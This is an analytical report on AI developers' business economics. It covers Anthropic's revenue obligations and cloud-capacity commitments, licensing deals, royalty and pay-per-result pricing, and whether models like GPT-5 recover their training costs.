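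The $13.8 billion has two parts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). One is deferred revenue, which is typically money customers have paid for service they haven't yet received. The other is the part of non-cancellable agreements that Anthropic hasn't yet recorded as revenue. A customer that signs for a minimum and uses it up early drops out of the figure, even if it keeps buying at the same rate.

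Customers have bought far more than they had to. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent at the end of September. On the usual definition, customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even after counting those who left. A forecast based on signed contracts would have missed nearly all of that growth. But most of these customers are just as free to cut back, and we can't infer from a measure taken during a boom how many of them would.

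Signed commitments are also growing more slowly than revenue. Remaining performance obligations rose by 28 per cent between June and September, from $10.8 billion, while quarterly revenue rose by 47 per cent. At each quarter's pace, the signed amount equalled about 12 weeks of sales at the end of June and less than 11 at the end of September. Anthropic has been pushing customers towards multi-year minimums, but up to September these commitments hadn't kept up with its metered sales.

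### What a minimum-spend deal does for each side

Suppose a firm expects to use 2 trillion tokens a year, which would cost $10 million at a list price of $5 per million tokens. Anthropic offers to charge $4 per million tokens if the firm commits to spending $8 million a year for three years. (The figures are invented.) If the firm's usage matches its forecast, it saves $2 million a year. If usage falls below 1.6 trillion tokens a year, the firm would have paid less at the list price.

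Falling prices are a bigger danger to the firm. If a rival offers equally good work for $2 per million after the first year, the firm could get its 2 trillion tokens for $4 million, but it still owes Anthropic $8 million. Over the remaining two years it overpays by $8 million, more than the $2 million it saved in the first. A customer who expects this needs a very large discount before signing. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long-term contracts to avoid being locked in.

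For Anthropic, the deal protects revenue better than it protects profit. If serving a million tokens costs $1.50, the firm's 2 trillion tokens cost $3 million to serve and leave $5 million. If Anthropic instead matches the rival's price of $2 to keep the firm happy, and the firm doubles its usage to use up its commitment, Anthropic still collects the contracted $8 million. But serving the firm now costs $6 million, which leaves only $2 million.

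Without a minimum spend, a price cut lowers revenue unless usage rises enough to make up for it. Kedrosky (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's usage fees in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. This gives Anthropic good reason to want minimums and customers good reason to refuse them. If customers start signing long deals at small discounts, that would be evidence that they don't expect a cheap substitute soon.

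### Which commitments Anthropic can get out of

Four suppliers account for a large part of the bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three big cloud companies. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the terms for Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out data centres it built for its own AI models.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
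|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or block by block if it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

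Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums, which total $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The prospectus's table of obligations does not include further purchases of computing on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

The amendment of 2 November puts about $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent of the total across all suppliers at that date, in a separate class. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), these arrangements either carry termination rights that a party can already use or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, a site or a permit. Excluding them leaves about $682 billion, and contracted revenue equals only 2 per cent of that.

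Very little of the flexibility comes in the first year. Of the $69.8 billion that the amendment listed as due within 12 months, only $4.3 billion is conditional. If sales fell next spring, Anthropic would still owe nearly all of the year's payments.

Some of the conditions are also of little help to Anthropic. For example, if the company Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Anthropic would no longer owe the payments, but it would also lose the computers, possibly when it had customers waiting for them. As the previous section explained, an option is valuable to a developer when the developer decides whether to use it, but this outcome depends on Lambda and its landlord.

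### The SpaceX exit clause

The SpaceX deal is closer to a real option, though both sides hold it. Under the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

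By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had changed the terms. Anthropic's payment rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one of the two agreements and from March 2027 on the other, so Anthropic could leave both by about the end of May 2027.

Anthropic will spend the full "up to $120.5 billion" only if both companies keep the agreements going. If either side gave notice on both at the first chance, Anthropic would pay less than $25 billion from October 2026 until the agreements ended, even at the full rate.

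Anthropic would want to leave the agreement if demand for Claude dropped or cheaper capacity arrived. SpaceX would want to leave if chips stayed scarce, because it could then ask for a higher price or keep the machines for its own models. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the notice period opens about nine months before Anthropic expects to start paying most of the $213.8 billion for conditional capacity. SpaceX could therefore leave before some of the replacement capacity exists.

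Anthropic pays heavily for this kind of flexibility. In the September quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under its costlier short-term commitments. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, paid it about $5.0 billion in the same quarter. The two sums are close, but Cape Fear Advisors stop short of saying they are the same money.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open. It secures the buildings and power for those sites early but orders the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. This seems a sensible way to keep some flexibility, since buildings and power take years to arrange and the best chip to buy changes often.

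### Suppliers share the risk

The value of a commitment depends on the buyer's ability to pay. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's annual revenue. The commitments equal 1.5 per cent of revenue for Amazon, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft and 4.1 per cent for Google's parent, Alphabet. They equal 39 per cent for Akamai, which has a seven-year deal worth $11.6 billion, and 63 per cent for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, they are about 23 times current revenue.

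Amazon could lose Anthropic's payments and carry on much as before, but Nscale would find that much harder. A supplier in Nscale's position might well accept lower payments rather than see so large a customer fail. Smaller suppliers would have little to gain from enforcing their contracts against a company that had run out of money, so some of the $900.9 billion may be less binding in practice than the legal terms suggest.

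Other firms have taken on part of the risk. A financing company bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has borrowed about $35 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If future versions of Claude sell badly and Anthropic can't pay the rent, lenders would turn to Broadcom for repayment.

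Amazon is an investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier, and values its notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. A supplier with no stake would sell capacity to Anthropic only if it expected payment, but Amazon may also do so because a bigger Anthropic raises the value of its holding. Amazon's willingness to build for Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence about future demand than that of a supplier with no stake.

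### Microsoft's licence to models OpenAI hasn't built

Anthropic's customers mostly buy whatever models it currently offers, but Microsoft has a contract that explicitly covers models OpenAI has yet to develop. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence originally covered every future model except artificial general intelligence (AGI), which both companies thought would be worth most. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one.

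The two companies removed that gap in October 2025. They extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and included systems beyond AGI. They also agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI in turn committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud platform. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. The announcement did not mention a right for either side to end the licence early.

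Microsoft paid for its licence to seven years of OpenAI's future models mostly in advance, by investing some $13 billion, so OpenAI does not receive a large licence income from it. Under the remaining revenue share, OpenAI pays Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors report from OpenAI's leaked accounts that Microsoft supplied $303 million of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, or 2.3 per cent of the total. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft.

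Microsoft took the risk that OpenAI's later models would disappoint, and in return OpenAI gave up part of the gain if they succeeded. OpenAI needed the money before it had anything to sell, so this may have been the best deal it could get. But a developer that funds its future models by selling rights to them early has less to earn from them later.

The licence also makes Microsoft a competitor to OpenAI. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and, under the April terms, owes OpenAI no share of those sales. In the price formula from the previous section, a rival with the same model leaves no gap in quality, so OpenAI can charge customers who are happy to buy from either company at most about what Microsoft charges. Microsoft has little reason to start a price war because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI would still be in a stronger position if nobody else could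 sell its best models.

### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would base the next generation of its models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's models would run features such as a new version of Siri, its voice assistant. The companies called the agreement "multi-year" but gave no price, end date or exit terms. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

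If that report is right, the agreement is a licence in the narrow sense, and it covers models that were unfinished when the two sides signed. The fee is also low, at less than 50 cents a year for each of the more than two billion Apple devices in use, although many of those are too old to run the new features. It would add about a quarter of one per cent to the revenue of Google's parent, which is roughly $400 billion a year.

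Apple was in a good position to bargain. Bloomberg had reported that Apple considered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apple had built ChatGPT into its software in 2024. Siri's users may also never learn whose model produced an answer, so Apple can change supplier without asking them to change anything. Google may value the deal for reasons besides the fee, such as keeping a rival developer off the iPhone, and the low price may partly reflect that.

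The reported price is evidence against the idea that a developer can charge in proportion to the value of the product that uses its model, at least when the buyer owns the product and can choose among several models. But we can't infer from one price what other buyers would pay.

### When the contracts run out

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, while some of Anthropic's capacity commitments run to 2045. Developers will have to sell most of what that capacity produces in the later years to customers who have not yet signed contracts or agreed prices.

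Renewals will depend heavily on a few buyers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, according to Sacra. Their share was lower in the third quarter, at 21 per cent, so the dependence seems to be easing. Anthropic estimates that another 5 to 7 per cent of nine-month revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, and it may have to turn some of that business away.

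Customers have also been complaining about cost. In June, Altman called this "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found many disappointed with their gains. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the following quarter, so the complaints had not yet led to a general cut in spending.

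Customers sometimes leave for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing legal contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic had hoped to earn more by selling finished products as well as access to its models, but this product lost it some of Spellbook's business, and a minimum-spend contract would only have delayed that loss.

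## Royalties and payment by result

Apple reportedly pays Google less than 50 cents a year per device for its models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has described a kind of licence that could earn a developer far more, because its income would rise with the customer's sales. On OpenAI's podcast in January 2026, she gave the example of a company that licenses OpenAI's technology and finds a new drug. "The drug takes off, and we get a licensed portion of all its sales," she said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. At Davos, she suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to the drug itself, The Information reported.

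Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of anything its users discovered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar was talking about large organisations that had shown interest in such partnerships. He said OpenAI wasn't doing this yet, and that any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and wouldn't affect individual users.

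In February, Altman described a more generous version, in which OpenAI could cover the cost of a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" on what the company found. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026).

The next day, Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compared this to offering Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a cut of his next book. The comparison understates the contribution of a model that can propose new molecules, but Albergotti's main objection is sound. Drugs designed with AI do better than others in the first phase of trials, which tests safety, yet they are no more likely to win approval. If trials are the main obstacle, the drug company still bears most of the cost and risk, so it has little reason to give up much of its sales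 for help with the earlier work.

### What OpenAI has signed since

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed any revenue from royalties on customers' products. OpenAI announced a partnership with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk in April 2026, after others with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio. Neither Novo Nordisk nor OpenAI replied when asked whether the new deal included a share of drug sales, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*.

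OpenAI has instead taken shares in companies that use its models. In December 2025 it announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds accounting and IT services businesses (OpenAI, 2025). The deal involved no money. Lamba and Hu (2025) explain in *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* that OpenAI supplies a research team and other resources in return for the stake. Altman also reportedly offered $2 million of tokens to each startup in the current batch at Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, in exchange for future shares. Konduparty reports that critics worried about lock-in and about how much of their companies the founders would give up.

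Owning shares avoids the hardest question in a royalty contract, which is how much of a result came from the model. OpenAI gains if Thrive's businesses become more profitable for any reason, but it also loses if they do badly for reasons unrelated to AI. A gain on shares also isn't licence revenue.

Both developers are also moving further into drug development. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI bought the company, whose software agents monitor studies and look for delays. That is closer to the bottleneck Albergotti described than a tool for finding molecules. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* reports that Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, and took over its programmes as Anthropic's first drug-development efforts. A developer that owns a drug doesn't need a royalty, but Anthropic's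 programmes are unlikely to bring in much money soon, because the company has said they will concentrate on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports.

### Why a royalty needs its own contract

OpenAI's standard business terms assign its rights in a model's output to the customer, as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms. OpenAI's consumer terms do much the same. Under these terms, OpenAI has no claim on a promising molecule that a biologist finds with ChatGPT. To get a share, it would have to negotiate one beforehand.

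Patents wouldn't give OpenAI much of a claim either. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company pledged to use its patents only defensively, provided others don't attack it or its users. American patent law recognises only humans as inventors, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review, so OpenAI couldn't claim a drug by naming its model as the inventor.

Even the owner of a patented research method may have no claim on what other people find with it. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), Housey owned a patented method of screening for drugs. It argued that a drug Bayer had found abroad with this method was "made by" the method, so importing the drug would infringe the patent. An American appeals court disagreed, because the method had produced information about the drug and not the drug itself.

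A contract can name a research programme and require the drug company to pay a royalty on any drug that comes from it, so nobody has to decide how much the model contributed. This works best when the developer does much of the design. A drug company whose staff use a chatbot for email, code and reading papers would be unlikely to agree to pay OpenAI a 2 per cent royalty on everything it later sells.

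The developer also has to check what it is owed. Drug sales are fairly easy to audit because companies track them by product, though the two sides can still argue over rebates and discounts. Gains from financial modelling, another field in Friar's post, would be much harder to audit. A bank would have to show the developer its trading records, and the two would have to agree on how much the bank would have earned without the model.

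### Royalties on research tools

Biotechnology companies tried something similar in the 1980s and 1990s. The owner of a research tool, such as a genetically altered mouse, would ask for rights in whatever a scientist later discovered with it. A right to a share of sales from those discoveries was called a reach-through royalty.

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg accepted that reach-through terms could suit both sides. A researcher with little money could use the tool at once and pay only if the work succeeded, while the owner could swap a small, certain fee for a chance of a large one. But they objected that a drug usually depends on many tools. If the owners of eight tools each ask for 2 per cent, the drug company owes 16 per cent of sales before it has paid for trials or manufacturing. Each owner also has to join later negotiations,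 and Heller and Eisenberg expected owners to overvalue their own contributions, so some useful drugs might never reach patients because the owners couldn't agree.

Interviews published in 2003 by John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen suggest that this happened less often than Heller and Eisenberg feared. The roughly 70 people they interviewed in industry and universities reported almost no promising projects that had stopped over access to research tools. Firms took licences, invented around patents, used tools abroad or infringed. That was good for medicine, but it should worry anyone who hopes to collect such royalties, because several of those responses leave the tool's owner unpaid.

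Some owners did collect royalties. Stanford University licensed the basic patents on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, to 468 companies before the patents expired in 1997. According to a study by Maryann Feldman, Alessandra Colaianni and Connie Liu, the licensees sold about $35 billion of products and paid about $255 million. That is about 0.7 per cent of sales, for a technique on which the biotechnology industry depended.

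Stanford had advantages that an AI developer lacks. Its patents covered making the products as well as doing the research, and no rival could legally offer the same technique for a flat fee. If Stanford collected only 0.7 per cent with those advantages, 2 per cent for using one of several similar models looks ambitious.

### What drug-discovery deals pay

Companies that design drugs with AI already sign contracts that include royalties. Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, announced two in January 2024, one with Eli Lilly (Isomorphic Labs, 2024) and one with Novartis (Goodwin, *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis*, 2024). Insilico Medicine signed a larger deal with Lilly in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion*, 2026). Milestones are payments due only if a drug passes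 certain stages, such as entering trials or winning approval.

| Deal | Upfront | Milestones, at most | Upfront share of headline value | Royalty on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly | $45 million | $1.7 billion | 2.6% | up to low double digits |
| Isomorphic and Novartis | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | 3.0% | mid-single to low double digits |
| Insilico and Lilly | $115 million | about $2.6 billion | 4.2% | tiered, rates not given |

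In all three deals, more than 95 per cent of the headline value, the figure newspapers usually quote, depends on drugs succeeding. About 90 per cent of drug candidates fail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026).

The royalty rates are well above 2 per cent, so drug companies will share revenue from their sales with an AI company under some conditions. But Isomorphic designs molecules for particular diseases with its own chemists and specialised models. Its partners are buying drug candidates, which are a much larger contribution than general access to a model.

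Isomorphic has also needed patience. It began in 2021 and had no turnover in 2023, when it lost £60 million, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend*. As of May 2026, no patient had received a drug it had designed, R&D World reported, and it had delayed its first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Dogum notes that it raised another $5 billion in November, partly to take its drugs towards trials. Investors are clearly willing to wait, but Isomorphic has no income from approved drugs, so it is too early to tell whether they are right.

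Schrödinger, an American company, is a useful comparison because it sells software for simulating molecules and also works on drugs with partners, and its annual reports separate the two kinds of income. Software brought in most of the money and was much steadier, growing from $159 million in 2023 to $180 million in 2024, while drug-discovery revenue fell from $58 million to $27 million.

Schrödinger's best result from drug discovery came from its shares in Nimbus, a company it helped to found in 2009. Schrödinger received about $147 million in 2023, more than twice its drug-discovery revenue that year, after Nimbus sold a psoriasis drug to Takeda for $4 billion. The money came 14 years after Nimbus was founded, but the size of the payment may help explain why OpenAI has been asking for shares.

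### $50 million now, or 2 per cent later

Suppose a drug company offers a developer a choice between $50 million today and 2 per cent of a future drug's sales. The drug has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the market. If it does, it sells $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in year ten, so the royalty is $20 million a year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the royalty is worth

0.10 × Σ 20/(1.10)ᵗ = $5.2 million

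today, where *t* runs from 10 to 19. The upfront payment is worth almost ten times as much. The next table repeats the sum without discounting and at 15 per cent.

| Discount rate | Value if the drug were certain to succeed | Value with a 10% chance | Royalty rate worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $20 million | 5% |
| 10% | $52.1 million | $5.2 million | 19% |
| 15% | $28.5 million | $2.9 million | 35% |

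At 15 per cent, the $50 million would be the better choice even if the drug were certain to succeed.

The head of Novartis, Vas Narasimhan, has said that new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, according to The Decoder. If sales in the example began four years earlier and the chance of success doubled to 20 per cent, the royalty would be worth $15.3 million at a 10 per cent discount rate, nearly three times as much as before. A royalty rate of 6.6 per cent would then match the $50 million. A drug that sold $10 billion a year would earn the developer even more. But all developers' models might speed up drug development in this way, and the drug company could then ask several developers to compete on the royalty rate.

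Few customers would pay $50 million for access to a model, so the realistic alternative to a royalty is often an ordinary usage bill. If a small biotechnology company needs $3 million of model use that costs the developer $1 million to serve, a royalty worth $5.2 million is the better deal for the developer, provided it can wait. Waiting is a problem for companies with large bills. The first royalty on a drug that reaches the market in year ten would arrive around 2036, but Anthropic owes $451.6 billion for capacity and leases by the end of 2030.

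### Who would choose to pay a royalty

Payment by result most helps customers who are short of cash. A startup with one promising drug may not be able to afford millions of dollars of model use. Under such a deal, it owes nothing if the drug fails, and it can run as many experiments as the developer allows without paying for each one. The developer can bear the risk more easily than the startup because it can spread it across many drugs. With 100 such deals and a 10 per cent success rate, it can expect about ten successes. Albergotti reported a related argument by Altman that scientific discovery with AI may need so much capital that OpenAI should, in some cases, think of itself as an investor.

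Offering the choice has a drawback for the developer, because customers know more about their own drugs than it does. Suppose two companies can each choose between a $5 million usage bill and the 2 per cent royalty from the example. A company that thinks its drug has a 20 per cent chance of success expects the royalty to cost $10.4 million, so it pays the bill. One that thinks its chance is 5 per cent expects the royalty to cost $2.6 million, so it chooses the royalty. A developer that expects royalties from an average set of drugs could therefore end up with the worst ones. To avoid this, it would have to judge drugs as a specialist investor does, which is a different business from selling tokens.

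Large drug companies have less need of a royalty deal, since they can pay cash for use and go to another supplier if one insists on royalties. Bristol Myers Squibb is deploying Claude to streamline work and handle large volumes of information, according to BioSpace's *Lilly, BMS, Incyte strike deals to keep biopharma's AI integration rolling*. Specialised suppliers also sell access. Latent Space describes four large deals for AI tools at the drug industry's main conference in January 2026, and notes that such deals are new because AI companies in this field have usually ended up developing their own drugs. Boltz, which grew out of open-source models, says it works with six of the 20 largest drug companies and that paying customers' usage has grown 50-fold since June, according to Dogum.

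### Paying for resolved customer queries

Sellers of customer-service software have made more progress with payment by result. The result arrives within days and is fairly easy to define, because the software either settles a customer's question or doesn't. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves and nothing for the rest, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*.

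This kind of pricing rewards the seller for a better model. Suppose each conversation costs the seller 20 cents to handle, and the seller charges 99 cents for each one the agent resolves. If the agent resolves half of 1,000 conversations, the seller collects $495 and keeps $295. If a better model resolves 70 per cent, the seller collects $693 and keeps $493. Its profit rises by two-thirds without a price increase, whereas a seller paid by the token would earn the same from both models if they used the same number of tokens. But a rival with an equally good model could make money at 60 cents a resolution, so the seller keeps the gain only while its model is better than its rivals'.

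The seller also takes the risk of failure. If each conversation costs it 20 cents, it loses money when it resolves fewer than about one in five. Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing, But SaaS Vendors Need To Be Wary* warns that poor prompts and complicated systems can push up computing costs, while the price per result stays fixed.

Sellers have changed their terms as they learned what customers would accept. Zendesk narrowed its definition of a result in May 2026. It now bills only for resolutions that an AI model confirms within 72 hours, and no longer charges for cases the AI passes to a person. Customers who commit to a volume pay roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution. Salesforce launched its agent at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved anything. Customers found that expensive and hard to predict, so Salesforce introduced a charge of about 10 cents per action,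 which also applies when an action fails. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*, Salesforce now also negotiates contracts tied to extra sales or lower costs.

Those contracts bring back the attribution problem. PYMNTS cites a warning from the payments company Stripe that a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers could dispute who deserves the credit. Charges for resolved queries can also be contentious. My AskAI, a smaller seller of customer-service software, objects in *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) that the seller decides what counts as success and bills customers for resolutions that their own work made possible. My AskAI has an interest in saying so because it chose to charge for usage instead, but a customer who spent months writing clear help pages might well agree.

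Payment by result is still uncommon. Bratton reports in *ServiceNow and FedEx Reflect the Great AI Pricing Divide* that 5 per cent of 230 business software companies surveyed charged for AI mainly by outcome, and 31 per cent expected to do so by mid-2029. Buyers seem less keen. In a Futurum Group survey cited by TNW, 43 per cent preferred to pay for use and 27 per cent for outcomes.

OpenAI has begun letting some of its largest customers pay only when its AI completes the job, according to TNW's account of an August 2026 report by The Information. The report gave a fully handled customer-service query as an example, but no prices or customers' names. In September, Friar said OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes, Reuters reported. OpenAI hasn't disclosed any revenue from these trials. TNW points out that success will be harder to define for the long, many-step tasks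 OpenAI wants its agents to do.

A price per result also differs from a share of the value. Intercom's listed price is 99 cents whether its agent resets a password or persuades a customer to keep a $10,000 contract. To charge more for saving the contract, a seller would have to know what it was worth and convince the business using the agent that the agent had saved it.

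## Company accounts: does a model earn back its cost?

Until developers receive royalties, they have to recover the cost of developing a model from usage fees and subscriptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that they already do. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." He added that inference was already fairly profitable and that the largest cost was training the next generation of models.

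### Each model as a separate business

Amodei explained the idea on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. According to *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts), his example began with a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In the example, each later model costs ten times as much as the one before it and also brings in twice its cost the following year.

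| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if training costs stop rising | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The company loses more every year until 2026, although every model brings in twice what it cost to train. The losses come entirely from paying for a bigger model before it has any customers.

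The table leaves out the cost of inference (answering customers' requests). If inference takes half of the revenue, each model earns back exactly its training cost. If it takes 70 per cent, the $100 million model recovers $60 million. To break even, a model needs revenue equal to its development cost divided by its gross margin, which is twice the cost at a margin of 50 per cent and 3.3 times at 30 per cent. Amodei's claim therefore depends on the gross margin and on how long customers keep buying the model.

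### GPT-5's four months at the top

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*. Epoch AI, a research group, published the study in January and revised it in March. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The researchers had figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months, including older models such as GPT-4o.

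OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily in between, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over GPT-5's four months.

The study estimated inference costs from press reports that OpenAI's gross margin was 33 per cent in 2025, which implies that running its models cost about $8.8 billion that year. The GPT-5 period brought in a little under half of the year's revenue, so the study assigned it a similar share of the cost, or about $4 billion. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin near 30 per cent. Staff, marketing and administration cost about as much as that profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even over the period before paying for research.

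OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 needed ten months to earn that back, but it had four. The study's 90 per cent confidence interval for the gross margin is 25 to 45 per cent. Even at 45 per cent, GPT-5 would have needed more than seven months.

These figures also don't deduct the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, reportedly about 20 per cent. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and has little to do with what AI costs to run. That makes sense for judging the technology, but OpenAI's investors don't get the money. Deducting Microsoft's share cuts the gross profit to about $0.8 billion over the four months, and payback then takes more than two years.

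### Free users and the March revision

The revision raised the estimate for inference costs and lowered the one for marketing costs. The old marketing figure included computing for non-paying ChatGPT users, while the new one covers only things like advertising, promotions and sales campaigns.

A company's gross margin depends heavily on how it classifies the cost of serving free users. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on serving users in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went on paying users. Its gross margin is 33 per cent if the cost of free users counts as a direct cost, and about 66 per cent if it counts as marketing, on the grounds that the free version is how OpenAI finds paying customers. OpenAI spends the same amount either way, so a quoted gross margin means little unless we know which method the company used.

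The payback calculation avoids this problem if it includes the cost of serving free users under either name. OpenAI could save that money by no longer serving them, but it would lose some future subscribers and the chance to show advertisements to free users. Sevilla and colleagues thought in January that advertising to ChatGPT users could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year. The upper figure exceeds OpenAI's total revenue for 2025.

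### Which research belongs to GPT-5?

The $5 billion is the weakest number in the study, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. They counted costs from April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model. But GPT-5 used methods from o3 and its predecessor o1, so part of the cost of those models could be included too. It is also unclear which model's costs should include failed experiments.

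OpenAI spent an estimated $15 billion on research in 2025, or $1.25 billion a month. GPT-5's gross profit therefore paid for about seven weeks of research. The model counts as profitable only if we assign it no more than $2 billion of the $5 billion and no research spending from before April.

Arguably, GPT-5 should be assigned less than the full $5 billion, because some of the research will also improve GPT-6 and later models. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research, so it should be assigned part of that cost too. These two adjustments would roughly cancel out if OpenAI's budget were the same every year. Because the budget is rising fast, the first adjustment is probably larger, which improves GPT-5's result but leaves later models with more cost to recover.

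OpenAI's competitors learn from its research too, through published papers, departing staff and the product itself. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, according to the study. The part of the research that helps rivals does not raise OpenAI's future income and may lower it.

OpenAI also keeps many of its customers when it replaces a model. A firm that signed up for GPT-5 in September could move to GPT-5.2 in December without changing supplier, so GPT-5 helped bring in the fees the firm paid afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar point about investors, who may fund the next model because the last one showed progress.

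### Losses that come from growth

A developer with a good gross margin can lose money simply because it is growing. A developer with a 50 per cent margin and no costs except computing brings in two dollars in fees for each dollar of capacity it uses for customers. If it splits its capacity equally between customers and research, the fees cover the cost of both.

Now suppose it wants to put as much capacity into building each model as it will need for serving that model a year later. If its total capacity stays the same, it can still split it evenly. If its capacity triples every year, next year's customers will need three times as much as this year's, so it has to use a quarter of its capacity for customers and three-quarters for research. At a 50 per cent margin, the fees now cover only half of the computing bill. The developer would need a margin of 75 per cent to break even. In general,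 it needs

*m* = *g* / (1 + *g*)

where *m* is the gross margin and *g* is how many times larger its capacity is each year than the year before.

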